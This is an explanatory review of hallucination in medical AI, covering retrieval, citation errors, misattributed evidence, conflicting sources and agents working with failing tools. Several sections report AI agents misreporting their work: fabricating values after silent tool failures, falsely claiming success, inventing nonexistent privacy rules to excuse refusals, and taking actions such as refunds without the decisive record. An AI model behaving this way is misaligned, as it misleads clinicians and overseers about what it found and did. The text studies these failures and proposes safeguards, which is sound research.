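The systematic review *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare AI* identifies retrieval as the most widely studied remedy for hallucination in health care AI. Retrieval has worked very well in some studies. In *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues (2026) asked five models 50 questions about the German guideline on oral cancer, with and without access to its text. With access, the share of answers containing hallucinations fell from 42% to 4%. Accuracy improved mainly in the weaker models, but hallucination fell in all five, including GPT-5.

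Clinicians could tell 98.5% of the time whether an answer had used retrieval, so their ratings were not blind. The main figures come from a language model that graded the answers without being told which had used retrieval, but its ratings closely matched the clinicians', so it may share their bias. Still, bias alone is unlikely to explain a fall from 42% to 4%.

This result and Kim and colleagues' can both be right because the searches were different. Vollmer and colleagues wrote their questions from a single 156-page guideline and then searched that guideline, so the answer was always there. Their search had 92% recall in its top five passages. Kim and colleagues searched more than 50 million articles and passages for evidence that might not resemble the question. Many of the guideline questions also required details such as the official strength of a recommendation, which even a strong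 model may not produce correctly without a search.

Kim and colleagues' completeness figures allow a rough estimate of how good a search has to be. Suppose that retrieval adds *g* points of completeness for facts that the passages support and costs *l* points for facts that they don't. If the passages cover a share *c* of the facts, the net effect is

*c* · *g* − (1 − *c*) · *l*

which is positive only when *c* is greater than *l* / (*g* + *l*). Combining cited and uncited passages, *g* was about 1.2 for GPT-4o and 2.2 for Llama, while *l* was 1.7 and 7.3. Coverage would therefore have to exceed roughly 58% for GPT-4o and 77% for Llama, and the actual figure was 41%. The estimate assumes that gains and losses per fact would stay the same with a better search, so it is only a guide, but it shows why a mediocre search can be worse than none.

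Other medical studies of retrieval also have conflicting results. *Toward trustworthy diagnostic AI*, a paper on interpreting seizures, cites one study in which retrieval eliminated hallucinations from answers about radiology contrast agents. It cites another, on antibiotics to prevent heart infection, in which retrieval made two of three models less accurate.

There is good evidence that retrieval reduces hallucination when the collection is small and authoritative, contains the answer, and covers details that the model does not reliably know. The evidence does not support the same claim for broad searches in general, especially with strong models and well-known medicine. The effect also depends on how the system uses retrieval. GPT-5.4 gained nothing from reading passages before it answered benchmark questions. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*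 (Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid, 2026) instead had the same model answer from memory and then checked its claims against recent guidelines, and genuine errors in the final answers fell to 1.7%.

For drug X, retrieval is badly needed but unlikely to help, because the index lacks the right document and contains several convincing substitutes.

A system that passes a test of single questions may do worse in a conversation. Jung, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *RAG in clinical practice*, asked a clinical RAG system the same question 100 times at each of several conversation lengths. The hallucination rate was 5% when the question came first and 40% when it followed ten earlier exchanges.

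## When a real source does not support the claim

A citation can be wrong in four ways. The source may not exist. It may not say what the answer claims it does. It may say the same thing about a different drug, disease or patient. Or it may say what the answer says, but the answer leaves out context or contrary evidence that would change how a reader interprets it. Answers to the pharmacist's question about drug X and liver failure could contain all four errors.

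| Error | What the answer tells the pharmacist | What the pharmacist would find |
|---|---|---|
| Invented reference | A named trial found liver failure in patients on drug X. | Nobody has published such a trial. |
| The source does not say this | Drug Y causes liver failure in 3% of patients. | The cited paper describes three patients and gives no rate. |
| Misattributed evidence | Three patients developed acute liver failure on drug X. | The three patients were taking drug Y. |
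| Missing context | Three patients developed acute liver failure while taking drug Y. | All three had also taken an overdose of acetaminophen. |

Some of these errors take more effort to find than others. The pharmacist can expose an invented reference by searching for its title, but has to read the cited passage to notice a made-up rate or the wrong drug, and may have to read other papers to learn what the answer omitted. *When fluency outpaces provenance* argues that a displayed citation often shows only that the source exists, and sometimes doesn't show even that.

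### Invented references and wrong identifiers

Invented references are becoming more common in published research. A team led by Maxim Topaz at Columbia University audited nearly 2.5 million papers indexed in PubMed. About one in 277 papers from the first seven weeks of 2026 cited a paper that did not exist, up from one in 2,828 in 2023, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026). CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* explains that the team counted a reference as fabricated if it appeared in none of four databases, and as an ordinary error if the paper existed but the reference gave the wrong identifier. Paper mills, which produce fraudulent research for sale, also invent references, so AI is not the only cause. Literature assistants search PubMed, so they could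 copy an invented reference from a real paper.

*Citation Hallucination Determines Success* compared six medical AI systems that write research papers and found hallucination rates for references ranging from 2.9% to 36.8%.

Web search seems to make invented references rare while leaving many other citation errors. Yesil Science's *AI models fail at medical citations* (2026) describes a study by Shin and colleagues, who had Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash write 270 cardiology reviews with web search. They compared all 8,050 references with PubMed and found problems in 11.5% of GPT-5.5's, 29.2% of Claude's and 29.6% of Gemini's. Only 0.6% of the problems were fabrications, which works out to between 6 and 14 references. In 77% of the problem cases, the reference had a valid PubMed identifier that led to a different article from the one cited.

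Yesil Science calls these cases "misattributions", but they differ from misattributed evidence. A reference with the wrong identifier may still have the right title and authors, so a careful reader could find the paper, but a pharmacist who only clicks the link will reach an unrelated article.

A correct reference may not support the sentence it follows. SourceCheckup (2025) compared the medical statements in models' answers with the sources they cited. Some answers with valid links were not fully supported, even when the model used retrieval. Full support is harder to achieve in a long answer. If each statement independently has a 95% chance of being supported by its source, an answer with ten statements has only about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of being fully supported.

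### How a model comes to write a citation

When a correct answer is followed by a citation, readers will probably assume that the model found the fact in the document and cited it for that reason. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (Van Dort and Heuss, 2026) examines the internals of a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, to test this assumption.

They gave the model short factual questions, each in two versions. In one, the prompt included a document with the answer, such as "Kampala is the capital of Uganda." In the other, it included an irrelevant document of the same form. They then copied activations, the numbers that the model computes internally for each token, from one run into the other. After each swap, they measured how strongly the model preferred to open a citation bracket rather than end the sentence with a period. If *d* is that preference, the effect of a swap is

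score = (*d*_swapped − *d*_irrelevant) / (*d*_relevant − *d*_irrelevant)

A score of 1 means that the swap fully restored the citation, and 0 means that it did nothing.

Citation depended on many parts of the model, and disrupting one of them could remove more than 60% of the citation behavior. The process seems to start by matching names. An early layer processes "Uganda" in the document, and the model carries the result forward to "Uganda" in the question. Swapping the activations at that second "Uganda" was enough to restore or break the citation, even though the question was worded identically in both runs. The activations at the answer, "Kampala", were not among the most influential.

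Van Dort and Heuss conclude that the model relies heavily on shallow cues, such as matching names, when deciding whether to cite, and that it may make this decision alongside writing the answer instead of basing it on the answer. If so, a citation could be correct even though the model had answered from memory. Their evidence for the reliance on shallow cues is fairly strong, because they could change the model's citing behavior by adjusting the internal components they had identified. Strengthening these components restored over 90% of missing citations, and weakening them removed 9 of 13 spurious ones. It is less certain that the model decides to cite separately from writing the answer, since they did not trace how it produced its answers. They also studied only one 8-billion-parameter model, mostly with one document at a time, and none of the questions were specifically medical.

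Matching names is a reasonable shortcut because a document that names the subject of a question is usually relevant. It would work badly if the pharmacist's index gained a paper that studied patients taking drug Y but listed drug X in its introduction as a newer member of the class, because the paper would match a question about X.

### Evidence about the wrong drug

Caruzzo and colleagues call this error "deceptive grounding" and say it can pass checks for hallucination, faithfulness and real citations. A claim about drug X does not follow from a paper about drug Y, but checks can miss the mismatch because answers rarely repeat the drug's name in every sentence.

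An assistant might write the heading "Drug X and liver failure" and put three sentences under it, all citing a paper on drug Y. A program then splits the answer into sentences and compares each one with the paper.

| Sentence in the answer | What the paper says | Does the paper support it as written? | Does the paper support it if "the drug" means X? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Three patients developed acute liver failure while taking the drug." | Three patients on Y developed acute liver failure. | Yes | No |
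| "Symptoms began within eight weeks of starting the drug." | Symptoms began within eight weeks of starting Y. | Yes | No |
| "All three recovered after stopping the drug." | All three recovered after stopping Y. | Yes | No |

If the faithfulness score is the number of supported claims divided by the total, this answer scores 3/3, because the source is real and every detail matches it. But the pharmacist reads the sentences under their heading, which makes the score 0/3. A program could catch the error by adding the drug's name to each claim before comparing it with the source, or by separately checking which drug the evidence concerns, as Caruzzo and colleagues propose.

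Researchers measured misattribution in 13 models with a factorial test, which varies several conditions independently and tries them in combination. Under the most difficult conditions, misattribution rates ranged from 8% to 87%. Models with extra medical or biomedical training had especially high rates, up to 86.7%. The researchers designed these conditions to provoke the error, so the rates don't estimate how often it occurs in practice. They suggest that the choice of model matters a great deal, and that medical training is a poor basis for choosing one.

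The researchers also removed the clinical evidence about specific drugs from the retrieved documents. The models then stopped misattributing evidence, and all of their remaining errors were inventions. The researchers infer that the same trigger produces both errors and that the documents determine which one occurs. Filtering out the papers on drug Y would therefore not be enough for the pharmacist, because the assistant might invent findings about X unless it could also report that it had found nothing. The filter could still help a little, because an invented finding matches no passage and an ordinary faithfulness check is more likely to catch it.

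Caruzzo and colleagues found misattributed evidence for 7.8% of 740 drug-disease pairs in a deployed clinical system. The rate was 13.6% for recently approved drugs. These figures count every pair equally, so the rate clinicians encounter depends on which drugs they look up, and would be higher for a pharmacist who mostly looks up new ones.

The same error can occur within one patient's record. *EHRNote-ChatQA* (2026), a test of question answering over hospital discharge summaries, includes wrong answers that attach a correct clinical fact to the wrong admission. For example, an answer might report a kidney injury from a patient's 2023 admission as if it happened during the latest one. A program that checked this claim by searching the whole record for a kidney injury would find one and accept the claim.

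### Accurate answers that mislead

Wong and colleagues argue that accurate extracts can mislead patients because people draw conclusions from what a speaker chooses to mention. Someone who asks about the symptoms of a disease probably assumes that the disease exists, and a doctor who replied with only a list of symptoms would seem to agree. A system that takes questions literally and treats each source as a collection of separate facts can reinforce a false assumption in the same way.

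To test this, they sent 178 queries to Google's AI Overview and to Perplexity. Some of the queries concerned 13 disputed diagnoses. When the query was just the name of the condition, every response mentioned the dispute. When the query was about the symptoms, only 56% of Google's responses and 69% of Perplexity's mentioned it.

Other queries asked about the complications of 28 medical procedures. Google gave figures on how rare the complications were for 4% of these queries and Perplexity for 5%. Google mentioned the procedure's benefits for 6% and Perplexity for 10%. The researchers also asked why each procedure was safe and why it was dangerous. Each system's two answers cited mostly different pages. Their average Jaccard similarity, the number of pages both answers cite divided by the number either cites, was 0.16 for Google and 0.31 for Perplexity.

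An answer can mislead by leaving out part of the source it cites. One query about whether to get a double mastectomy produced a cited answer that many patients choose the operation for reasons such as wanting to avoid the cancer's return. The answer omitted the same source's statement that the operation prevents cancer no better than less invasive surgery, except in high-risk patients with certain mutations.

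One objection is that a system should answer only the question it receives. A patient who asks about complications may already know the benefits, and unrequested information can be patronizing or get in the way. Wong and colleagues reply that people tend to look for confirmation of what they already think, and that one-sided answers make this worse. The objection seems reasonable for a professional with a narrow question, such as a pharmacist who wants a list of known side effects. It is much weaker for a disputed diagnosis, because the missing information bears on whether the question makes sense.

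A more serious limitation is that the study examined only the answers and involved no patients. GPT-4o labeled the responses, and the researchers did spot checks. The researchers also designed the queries to expose the problem. The results are good evidence that these systems often left out important context, but the effect on patients is an inference.

### Do models hide disagreement between sources?

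If systems tend to hide disagreement, we would expect them to do so even when the prompt contains the evidence for both sides. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Biomedical Evidence Conflicts* with 3,602 questions, each with two to four PubMed abstracts. Reviewers sorted the questions into four groups, according to whether the abstracts were compatible, appeared to conflict because the conditions studied differed, had a real and unresolved conflict, or did not answer the question.

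The eight models, including GPT-6.1 Terra and Gemini 3.6 Flash, understated conflict when asked to classify it. On average, they labeled 34.9% of the unresolved conflicts as merely apparent and 29.7% of the apparent conflicts as compatible evidence.

For each unresolved conflict, the reviewers had chosen the conclusion with the better evidence. The models' written answers reached the same conclusion only 4% to 34% of the time, even with instructions on how to handle such conflicts. In 69% of the failures, the model had not settled on any main conclusion. For example, on whether a gene variant affects the risk of colorectal cancer, Qwen3.6-35B only listed the opposing studies, while Gemini 3.6 Flash cited a meta-analysis among the abstracts and concluded that the variant reduces risk.

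Models usually report both sides of a dispute when they are given studies from each side and a neutral question. This suggests that the wording of the question caused many of the omissions that Wong and colleagues found. Their results support this, since the same systems always mentioned the dispute when the query presupposed nothing. A model that can describe a dispute may still not mention it unprompted, so the remedy would be to have the system look for challenges to a question's assumptions.

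It is also debatable whether declining to choose should count as a failure. One question is how the hormone ANP affects renin, an enzyme that helps control blood pressure. Some rat studies report that ANP stimulates renin and others report that it inhibits renin, and the reviewers chose inhibition. Many readers would be better off knowing that the studies disagree. But if a randomized trial contradicts preliminary evidence, an answer that gives both equal weight is misleading.

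When Zhang and colleagues told the models which kind of conflict they faced and how to handle it, the share of answers that made a justified choice rose from 6.3% to 17.1%. But the share whose claims all had support in the abstracts fell by 3.8 percentage points, and the share that were internally consistent fell by 6 points.

MedGemma-27B, which has medical training, classified the evidence 7.4 points more accurately than the general model it is based on, but did worse overall than Qwen3.5-9B, a general model a third of its size. Some of the poor results from medical models may therefore come from the older models they are based on.

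*When Evidence Conflicts* (2026) gave six open-weight models a correct document and a contradictory one, and found that reversing their order changed both the models' answers and their confidence. If the assistant retrieved one paper linking drug Y to liver failure and another finding no link, its answer could depend on which paper the search ranked first.

### When the evidence itself is false

A model can also represent its sources accurately and still be wrong because the sources are wrong. In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) used a dataset called MedCounterFact to test how models respond to false trial evidence. They started with 203 questions from Cochrane reviews, each asking whether an outcome was higher, lower or the same with one treatment compared with another. Each question came with the reports of the relevant randomized trials.

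They then replaced the treatment's name throughout the question and the trial reports with a nonsense word such as "blirbex", an unrelated medical treatment, an everyday object such as a bowling ball, or a toxic or illicit substance such as mustard gas or heroin. This produced 809 items. The models could answer "higher", "lower", "no difference" or "uncertain".

The nine models chose "uncertain" fairly often without the trial reports. When given the reports, they mostly gave the answer that would have been correct for the original treatment, and none refused. A prompt urging skepticism helped only slightly. Even with that prompt, swapping in a false treatment raised each model's rate of "uncertain" answers by less than 13 percentage points on average.

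Expressions of doubt about the evidence were rare in the models' written reasoning. For toxic substances, up to 80% of responses gave no indication that anything was wrong. Some contained a rationalization, such as interpreting "SIM card" as a flat, possibly absorbable material. Exceptions included a response that described cocaine as an unsuitable part of HIV treatment and included doubts about the study's validity.

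The researchers also tracked how one small model internally represented the word "toaster" as it processed trials of toasters. The representation at first differed from that of a real treatment, but after about six mentions the two were hard to tell apart. The model seems to have initially encoded that a toaster is not a treatment, then lost that distinction as the false evidence accumulated.

These answers are partly reasonable, because the questions typically began "Given these studies", and a model that answers "higher" is correctly reporting the studies' findings. But the answers lacked a warning. To prompt one, Mo and colleagues tried having another model flag implausible evidence, and tried having the model answer from memory before it read the trials. Both methods made the two small models they were tested on slightly more cautious, but those models still tended to follow the evidence.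 All nine models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

Real sources are rarely this absurd, so their errors are harder to catch. A model that does not flag a trial of mustard gas is unlikely to flag a paper that misprints 1.2% as 12%.

The results for nonsense words show why making the model more skeptical is not a simple solution. For a model trained before drug X was approved, the drug's name is as unfamiliar as "blirbex". If the pharmacist's index included a sound trial of X, the model should accept it, even though its training data would not confirm that the drug exists. Telling the model to distrust evidence about unfamiliar treatments would make the assistant least useful for new drugs, because it depends most on retrieval there.

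## When nothing is found and the system does not say so

Suppose the pharmacist's assistant can now query FAERS and answers, "No reports of liver failure with drug X." The pharmacist might conclude that the database contains no such reports, or that drug X does not harm the liver. The search may also have failed. The assistant may be unable to tell these situations apart, because it has only the tool's output.

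### Four results that can sound alike

| What happened | What a tool might return | What the system should tell the pharmacist |
|---|---|---|
| The search ran and found no record. | `{"status": "ok", "total": 0, "results": []}` | "I searched FAERS for reports that mention both drug X and liver failure and found none. This does not show that X is safe for the liver." |
| The search failed. | `{"status": "error", "message": "timeout"}` | "The FAERS search timed out, so I don't know whether there are any reports." |
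| A record exists, but the system can't read it. | `{"status": "ok", "results": [{"id": 4417, "reaction": "[REDACTED]"}]}` | "There is a report on drug X, but I can't see the reaction, so I don't know whether it was liver failure." |
| A record shows no effect. | `{"status": "ok", "patients": 1200, "liver_failure": 0}` | "In one trial, none of the 1,200 patients taking drug X developed liver failure." |

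Only the trial result is direct evidence about drug X and the liver, and it is limited because a trial of 1,200 patients could easily miss a reaction that affects one in 1,000. The null result is much weaker evidence, because few people may have taken the drug in the four months since its approval.

Patient records need the same care. Many hospitals exchange records in a format called FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), which gives entries a status. Cuturrufo, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) point out in *PatientFlowSynth* that a laboratory result with the status "entered-in-error" is not a negative result. But a vaccination with the status "not-done" is evidence that the patient did not receive it. A hemoglobin test can have the status "final" but contain no value.

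### Empty results from bad queries

A success status often means only that the server replied. In *SilentProbe*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) sent slightly altered queries to live commercial databases. A search for people with the seniority level `vp` at companies of a certain size returned 28,417 results. The same search with `vice_president` returned none, and both replies had a success status. When they wrote the size range with a hyphen instead of a comma, the server ignored the range and returned 160,884 people, most of them at companies outside it.

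They then had 12 models answer ordinary questions with such tools. In 94 runs, the model got an empty result. In 41% of these runs the model wrongly told the user that nothing existed, and in 12% it invented a figure. The models tried a different term in only 11 runs, and none of the new terms worked. Listing the accepted terms in the tool's machine-readable description reduced failures on one search field from 88 of 88 attempts to 0 of 89. The researchers disclose that they are affiliated with the company whose service they used to reach the databases. The questions were not medical, but a drug database could fail in the same way if it filed reports under "hepatic failure" and the agent searched for "liver failure".

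When a search returns nothing, Li and colleagues recommend repeating it without the filter. For example, if FAERS returns reports on drug X once the agent removes "liver failure", the drug's name was probably right. The agent could then test the term "liver failure" by searching for it with an older drug known to cause liver failure.

Similar errors occur with clinical tools. *ART* (2026) describes agents that reported "no recent potassium level found" when the patient's record contained valid values, probably because of a faulty date filter or an incomplete query. Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, audited 15 biomedical tools, including those for ClinicalTrials.gov and the genetic database ClinVar. They confirmed 91 cases in which a call appeared to succeed but information was missing or misleading. Their agent generally disclosed obvious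 failures, such as an unavailable service, but often did not disclose these silent ones.

### Signalled and unsignalled failure

Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) directly measured the difference between signalled and unsignalled tool failures in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*. They call a failure *signalled* if the tool's reply shows that the call failed, and *unsignalled* if the reply has a success status but contains nothing usable.

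The benchmark has 1,024 items covering 16 fictional internal systems, such as banking, inventory and medical results, and eight types of failure. Each item asks for an exact value that only the tool can supply, such as the latest hemoglobin result for patient PT-55217. The model has to call the tool, which returns the same unusable reply on every attempt.

A second model then gave each response one of four labels. The examples below adapt the paper's bank-balance case to the hemoglobin question and assume that a tool returned `#Zx!!` as the value.

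| Label | Example |
|---|---|
| Honest report | "The laboratory system returned an unreadable value, so I can't give you the result." |
| Unfaithful refusal | "I am not permitted to view laboratory results." |
| Hedged | "The hemoglobin seems to be #Zx!!, but the data may be corrupt." |
| Fabrication | "The latest hemoglobin is 13.2 g/dL," or "The latest hemoglobin is #Zx!!" |

The paper counts both fabrications and unfaithful refusals as dishonest, which does not imply that the model intended to deceive:

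dishonest rate = (fabrications + unfaithful refusals) / all responses

The main results cover the 688 items that requested a value within the tool's described purpose. With a short prompt of the kind companies use in products, which told the model to base its answer on the value the tool returned, 97 responses (14.10%) were dishonest, and 96 of those were fabrications.

| What the tool returned | Status | Dishonest responses |
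|---|---|---|
| "[REDACTED]" in place of the value | ok | 45.3% |
| A corrupted value | ok | 23.3% |
| Outdated information or an unavailable value | ok | 18.6% |
| A reply without the necessary field | ok | 14.0% |
| No data | ok | 8.1% |
| A reply cut off before the value | ok | 3.5% |
| A server error | error | 0% |
| A timeout | error | 0% |

The model never gave a dishonest answer when the tool signalled the failure, but its rate of dishonest answers averaged 18.8% when the tool did not. The often-quoted 45.3% applies only to redacted values. The overall rate of 14.10% depends on the benchmark's equal mix of failure types, which a real hospital system would not have.

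The fabrication label covers errors of very different severity. A clinician who reads that a patient's hemoglobin is "#Zx!!" will know that something is wrong, but an invented 13.2 g/dL looks like a real result. The two highest fabrication rates are for redacted and corrupted values, where the model can repeat text from the reply, so many of these fabrications may be less dangerous.

The main experiments tested only Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the grader was Gemini 2.5 Pro, from the same family. One person checked a sample of 30 labels and mostly agreed with them. The researchers also ran Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b with three of the prompts and found the same general pattern, with higher rates in the smaller models. All four tested models date from 2025 and are well behind the best current ones, so 14.10% is not a good estimate for a clinical product in use today.

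### A required status line

Sethi and colleagues then added a short instruction to the prompt. The model had to write either `retrieval_status: OK` or `retrieval_status: FAILED` before answering, and to choose FAILED whenever the tool had not returned a usable value. The share of dishonest responses fell from 14.10% to 0.87% (6 of 688). Ninety-two responses improved and one got worse.

Two other instructions also told the model to check the tool's reply but gave it no failure status to report. They reduced the rate only to 4.51% and 6.54%. The researchers conclude that a model needs an explicit alternative to answering. This is plausible, but some of the improvement could come from the examples of unusable results in the status-line instruction, such as redacted, empty and unreadable ones, which closely match the failures in the benchmark.

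The line helped less in prompts from agent frameworks, the software kits developers use to build agents. Dishonest responses fell from 28.29% to 6.09% with CrewAI's prompt, from 13.41% to 3.56% with LlamaIndex's and from 12.06% to 5.81% with smolagents'.

Other software can read the line and block or flag the answer. When the model wrote FAILED, the answer below was an honest report more than 99% of the time. When it left the line out, it fabricated an answer nearly half the time, so a missing line is also a warning. This simple check is useful because language models are poor at spotting the problem afterwards. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) tested five models as judges of whether an agent had falsely claimed to finish a task. On one set of tasks, none scored above 0.65, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

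Every tool call in the benchmark fails, so a model that always wrote FAILED would get a perfect score. The results therefore can't show how often the line would make a model reject good data. The researchers also tested the line on only one model.

The instruction treats an empty result as a failure, which is sensible for a hemoglobin value that ought to exist. But a pharmacist's FAERS search can work correctly and find nothing, so two statuses are too few. A drug-safety system would need something like FOUND, NO MATCH, UNREADABLE and FAILED. If the tool returned the same empty list for NO MATCH and FAILED, the model could not reliably tell them apart, so the software around the tool would have to make that distinction.

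Zhan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *MedToolFault and MedGuard*, tested software of this kind on simulated patient records. Across nine model setups, agents failed 32.2% to 67.8% of tests when tools were faulty, on tasks they had completed when the tools worked. MedGuard, a program that sits between the agent and the tools, retries failed reads, fetches missing pages of results and checks that each record belongs to the right patient. It raised success on these tasks by 13.7 to 46.6 percentage points. Written instructions on how to recover from faults did not help Qwen3.5-9B (51.2% success, against 53.8% without them), while MedGuard raised its success to 71.8%.

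But on another set of tasks, MedGuard reduced the same model's successes under faults from 481 to 297 out of 732. The program had replaced detailed error messages with generic ones, and the model kept repeating invalid requests. A useful signal therefore has to identify what went wrong. The models were also fairly small, and MedGuard increased the number of improper changes that some of them made to patient records.

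### Visible failures and insistent users

Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) found in *Failure-Transparent Agents* that signalling a failure to a model does not ensure that the model reports it honestly. They gave six models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, 100 tasks in which a tool had visibly failed, for example because an attachment was missing or a program had crashed. They compared an ordinary prompt with one that told the model to be open about failures and one that required four fields: status, evidence, limitation and next action. People scored all 3,600 responses.

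| Share of responses | Ordinary prompt | Told to be open | Four required fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falsely claimed success | 22.8% | 9.3% | 0.8% |
| Included invented details | 28.3% | 14.3% | 0.8% |
| Useful to the user | 74.9% | 89.2% | 98.8% |

The false claims came mostly from two kinds of request. Among the first three models tested, the rate was 85.0% when the user demanded a choice between fixed options, and also high when the user asked the model to conceal the failure. It was close to zero when the request was neutral, was urgent or suggested an expected answer. The two studies therefore agree about ordinary requests. The pharmacist would risk a false answer by asking for "just a yes or no" after the FAERS search had timed out.

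Each kind of request used a different set of 20 tasks, so the wording may not explain the whole difference. As in Sethi and colleagues' benchmark, no tool succeeded, so the study can't show whether the four fields would make a model report failures that hadn't happened.

### Acting without the decisive record

An agent that can place orders or change records may also act on evidence it never obtained. In *From Evidence to Action*, Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026) built tasks in six fields, including healthcare operations, in which an agent has to establish certain facts before acting. For example, it has to confirm that a charge is a duplicate before refunding it. A clinical equivalent would be checking for a penicillin allergy before ordering amoxicillin.

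The researchers made one decisive record unavailable in each of 43 tasks. Three agents, based on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.8-Flash, still took the action in 66 of 129 runs. In 65 of those 66 runs, the agent had queried the tool that should have supplied the record, although it may not have requested that exact record or detected that it was missing.

Warning the agents that missing evidence does not imply safety had no clear effect, and they acted in 62 of 129 runs. They were much more cautious when the requester said that someone had already checked the missing record and found it satisfactory, acting in only 22 runs. The researchers interpret this to mean that the agents responded more to a claim that conflicted with the information available to them than to missing evidence alone.

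The warning had a weak effect, while the status line had a large one. This may be because an agent can read a warning and carry on, whereas the status line makes it commit to an assessment before it answers. The tasks and models differ too much to be sure, and with only 43 tasks per agent, the study could have missed a moderate benefit.

### "Insufficient evidence" for the wrong reason

Cuturrufo and colleagues tested whether agents could recognize insufficient evidence in a patient's chart. They made several versions of each chart so that the same question had different correct answers. Suppose that the question is whether a patient completed a vaccination at a particular visit. If *S* is the set of records that support the claim and *N* is the set that refute it, the correct label is:

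| | *N* is empty | *N* has a record |
|---|---|---|
| ***S* has a record** | Supported | Conflicting evidence |
| ***S* is empty** | Insufficient evidence | Refuted |

An agent whose search fails also ends up with two empty sets, so it can give the correct label, "insufficient evidence", without having looked at the relevant part of the chart.

The main experiment used GPT-5.6 Luna and charts for 225 synthetic patients. The agent usually had to start by finding the patient's most recent completed visit, which FHIR gives the status "finished", not "completed". Telling the agent this raised the share of fully correct answers, including citations and searches, from 40.7% to 51.3%. But in the 900 cases where the evidence really was insufficient, the agent labelled only 29.3% correctly, down from 49.2%.

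Without the hint, the agent found the right visit in 661 of those 900 cases. With it, the agent found the visit every time but often misread the records there. Of the 226 labels that changed from right to wrong, 170 were in cases where the agent found the visit only with the hint. In 40 of the 226, the agent labelled a vaccination claim as refuted when no usable record confirmed or contradicted it. Where the agent found the visit both with and without the hint, its accuracy hardly changed.

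Complete instructions worked much better. In a separate test on edited charts from 74 real patients, the researchers gave two models the full rules for interpreting each status. Both models then labeled all 148 cases of insufficient evidence correctly, up from 1 for GPT-5.6 Luna and none for GPT-5.6 Terra. The rules were the benchmark's own, so the result shows that the models could follow them but not that every hospital would accept them. In a small review, two clinicians agreed with the benchmark on all nine cases of insufficient evidence.

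Checking whether each search was complete shows that many of the agent's earlier correct labels came after failed searches. A developer who counted only correct labels would have missed this and concluded that the hint made the agent worse at recognizing missing evidence.

### Why models answer anyway

Researchers have proposed that models answer without evidence because their instructions require an answer, because agent frameworks give them no way to report failure, and because training rewards answering.

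Instructions clearly contribute. In Sethi and colleagues' main experiment, removing the instruction to base the answer on the tool's value lowered the dishonest rate from 14.10% to 10.17%. CrewAI's prompt, which most firmly requires a final answer, had the highest rate, 24.67%, although the researchers tested it with a slightly different procedure. However, a stricter version of their own instruction did not raise the rate, and about a tenth of responses were dishonest even without the instruction. The 85.0% rate for forced choices suggests that a user's demands can matter more than the operator's.

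The lack of a failure state has the strongest experimental support. Sethi and colleagues examined the prompts of nine frameworks and found that none specified what the model should do when a tool fails. Adding the status line nearly eliminated dishonest answers, even with the original instruction to rely on the tool still in place. Zhu and colleagues' four fields had a similar effect on newer models, but the fields changed several things at once, so it is unclear which change helped.

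The evidence about training is indirect. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Shi, Zhao and Song, 2025) found that a common form of further training, which rewards successful answers, could reduce models' refusals to answer unanswerable mathematics questions by more than 80%. Making unanswerable problems 10% of the training data largely restored the refusals. *The Reasoning Trap* (2025) found that training a model on school mathematics, with no tools involved, made it more likely to invent tool use when no suitable tool was available. Both results fit the idea that training which never rewards "I don't know" teaches models to guess, but neither study involved a tool that failed.

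### Blaming a rule that does not exist

A model can also hide a failure by inventing a reason for not answering. In *Guardrails as Scapegoats*, Singh (2026) gave four older models routine requests and tools that failed without a signal. With a neutral prompt, one of 396 usable responses blamed a restriction that didn't exist. When Singh added an instruction to prioritize privacy and not share restricted information, the number rose to 15 of 380 (3.95%). Nine of the 15 involved the medical-record tool. For instance, when a user asked for a patient's allergy history and the tool returned no usable data, one model replied that privacy and security protocols prevented it from accessing medical records, although no such protocol existed.

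A clinician who believed this might waste time requesting permission, and the hospital's technical staff would see what looked like a proper refusal and have no reason to look for a fault.

The model gave a false explanation for refusing, though the added instruction may have prompted the refusal, since medical records are usually confidential.

Singh also classed 56.6% of responses to the neutral prompt as fabrications. This figure is not comparable with Sethi and colleagues' 14.10% because Singh's category includes replies such as "there is no profile data available", which could be accurate if the tool had returned an empty list.

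A refusal with a valid reason can also be mistaken for one with an invented reason. Sethi and colleagues excluded 336 items from their main analysis because the requested value was outside the tool's described purpose, so a model was right to refuse for that reason. Their grading model still labelled some of these refusals as unfaithful, and a human annotator disagreed with all ten such labels in the sample. Anyone checking a refusal therefore needs both the tool's description and its reply. If there is no restriction in either of them or in the operator's written rules, the system should report a failed search.

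## Drug-safety systems and their safeguards

Even a perfect search of the FDA's database can find only the reactions that people have reported and recorded correctly. Companies are starting to try language models for some of this recording, so an error can enter the database long before a pharmacist searches it for a drug.

FAERS became part of the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS), which the FDA launched on March 11, 2026, though researchers still often use the older name. Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026) notes that the launch did not change what companies must report.

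### From a suspected reaction to a safety signal

A doctor who suspects that a drug caused a patient's liver failure can report the case to the FDA or to the manufacturer, which must then inform the FDA. Manufacturers also search medical journals for such cases. *Large Language Model-Enabled Adverse Event Identification in Scientific Publications* (Glaser, Raghu and colleagues) describes this search as mostly manual work that a language model could reduce.

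A valid individual case safety report needs an identifiable patient, an identifiable reporter, a suspected reaction and a suspected drug. Staff enter the details and code the reaction in MedDRA, a standard vocabulary of medical terms. They then check the report, assess it medically and send it to other databases. The Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS) describes these steps in *Artificial intelligence in pharmacovigilance* (2025), which it wrote with experts from regulators, companies and universities.

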